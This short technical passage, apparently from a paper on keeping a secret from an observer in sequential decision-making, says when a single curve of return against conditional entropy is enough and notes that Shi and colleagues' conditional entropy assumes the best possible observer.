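A single curve of return against conditional entropy is enough when the owner has one secret and knows which sensors the observer has and how many runs it will see. The conditional entropy used by Shi and colleagues assumes the best possible observer, so the curve covers every attack on that task.
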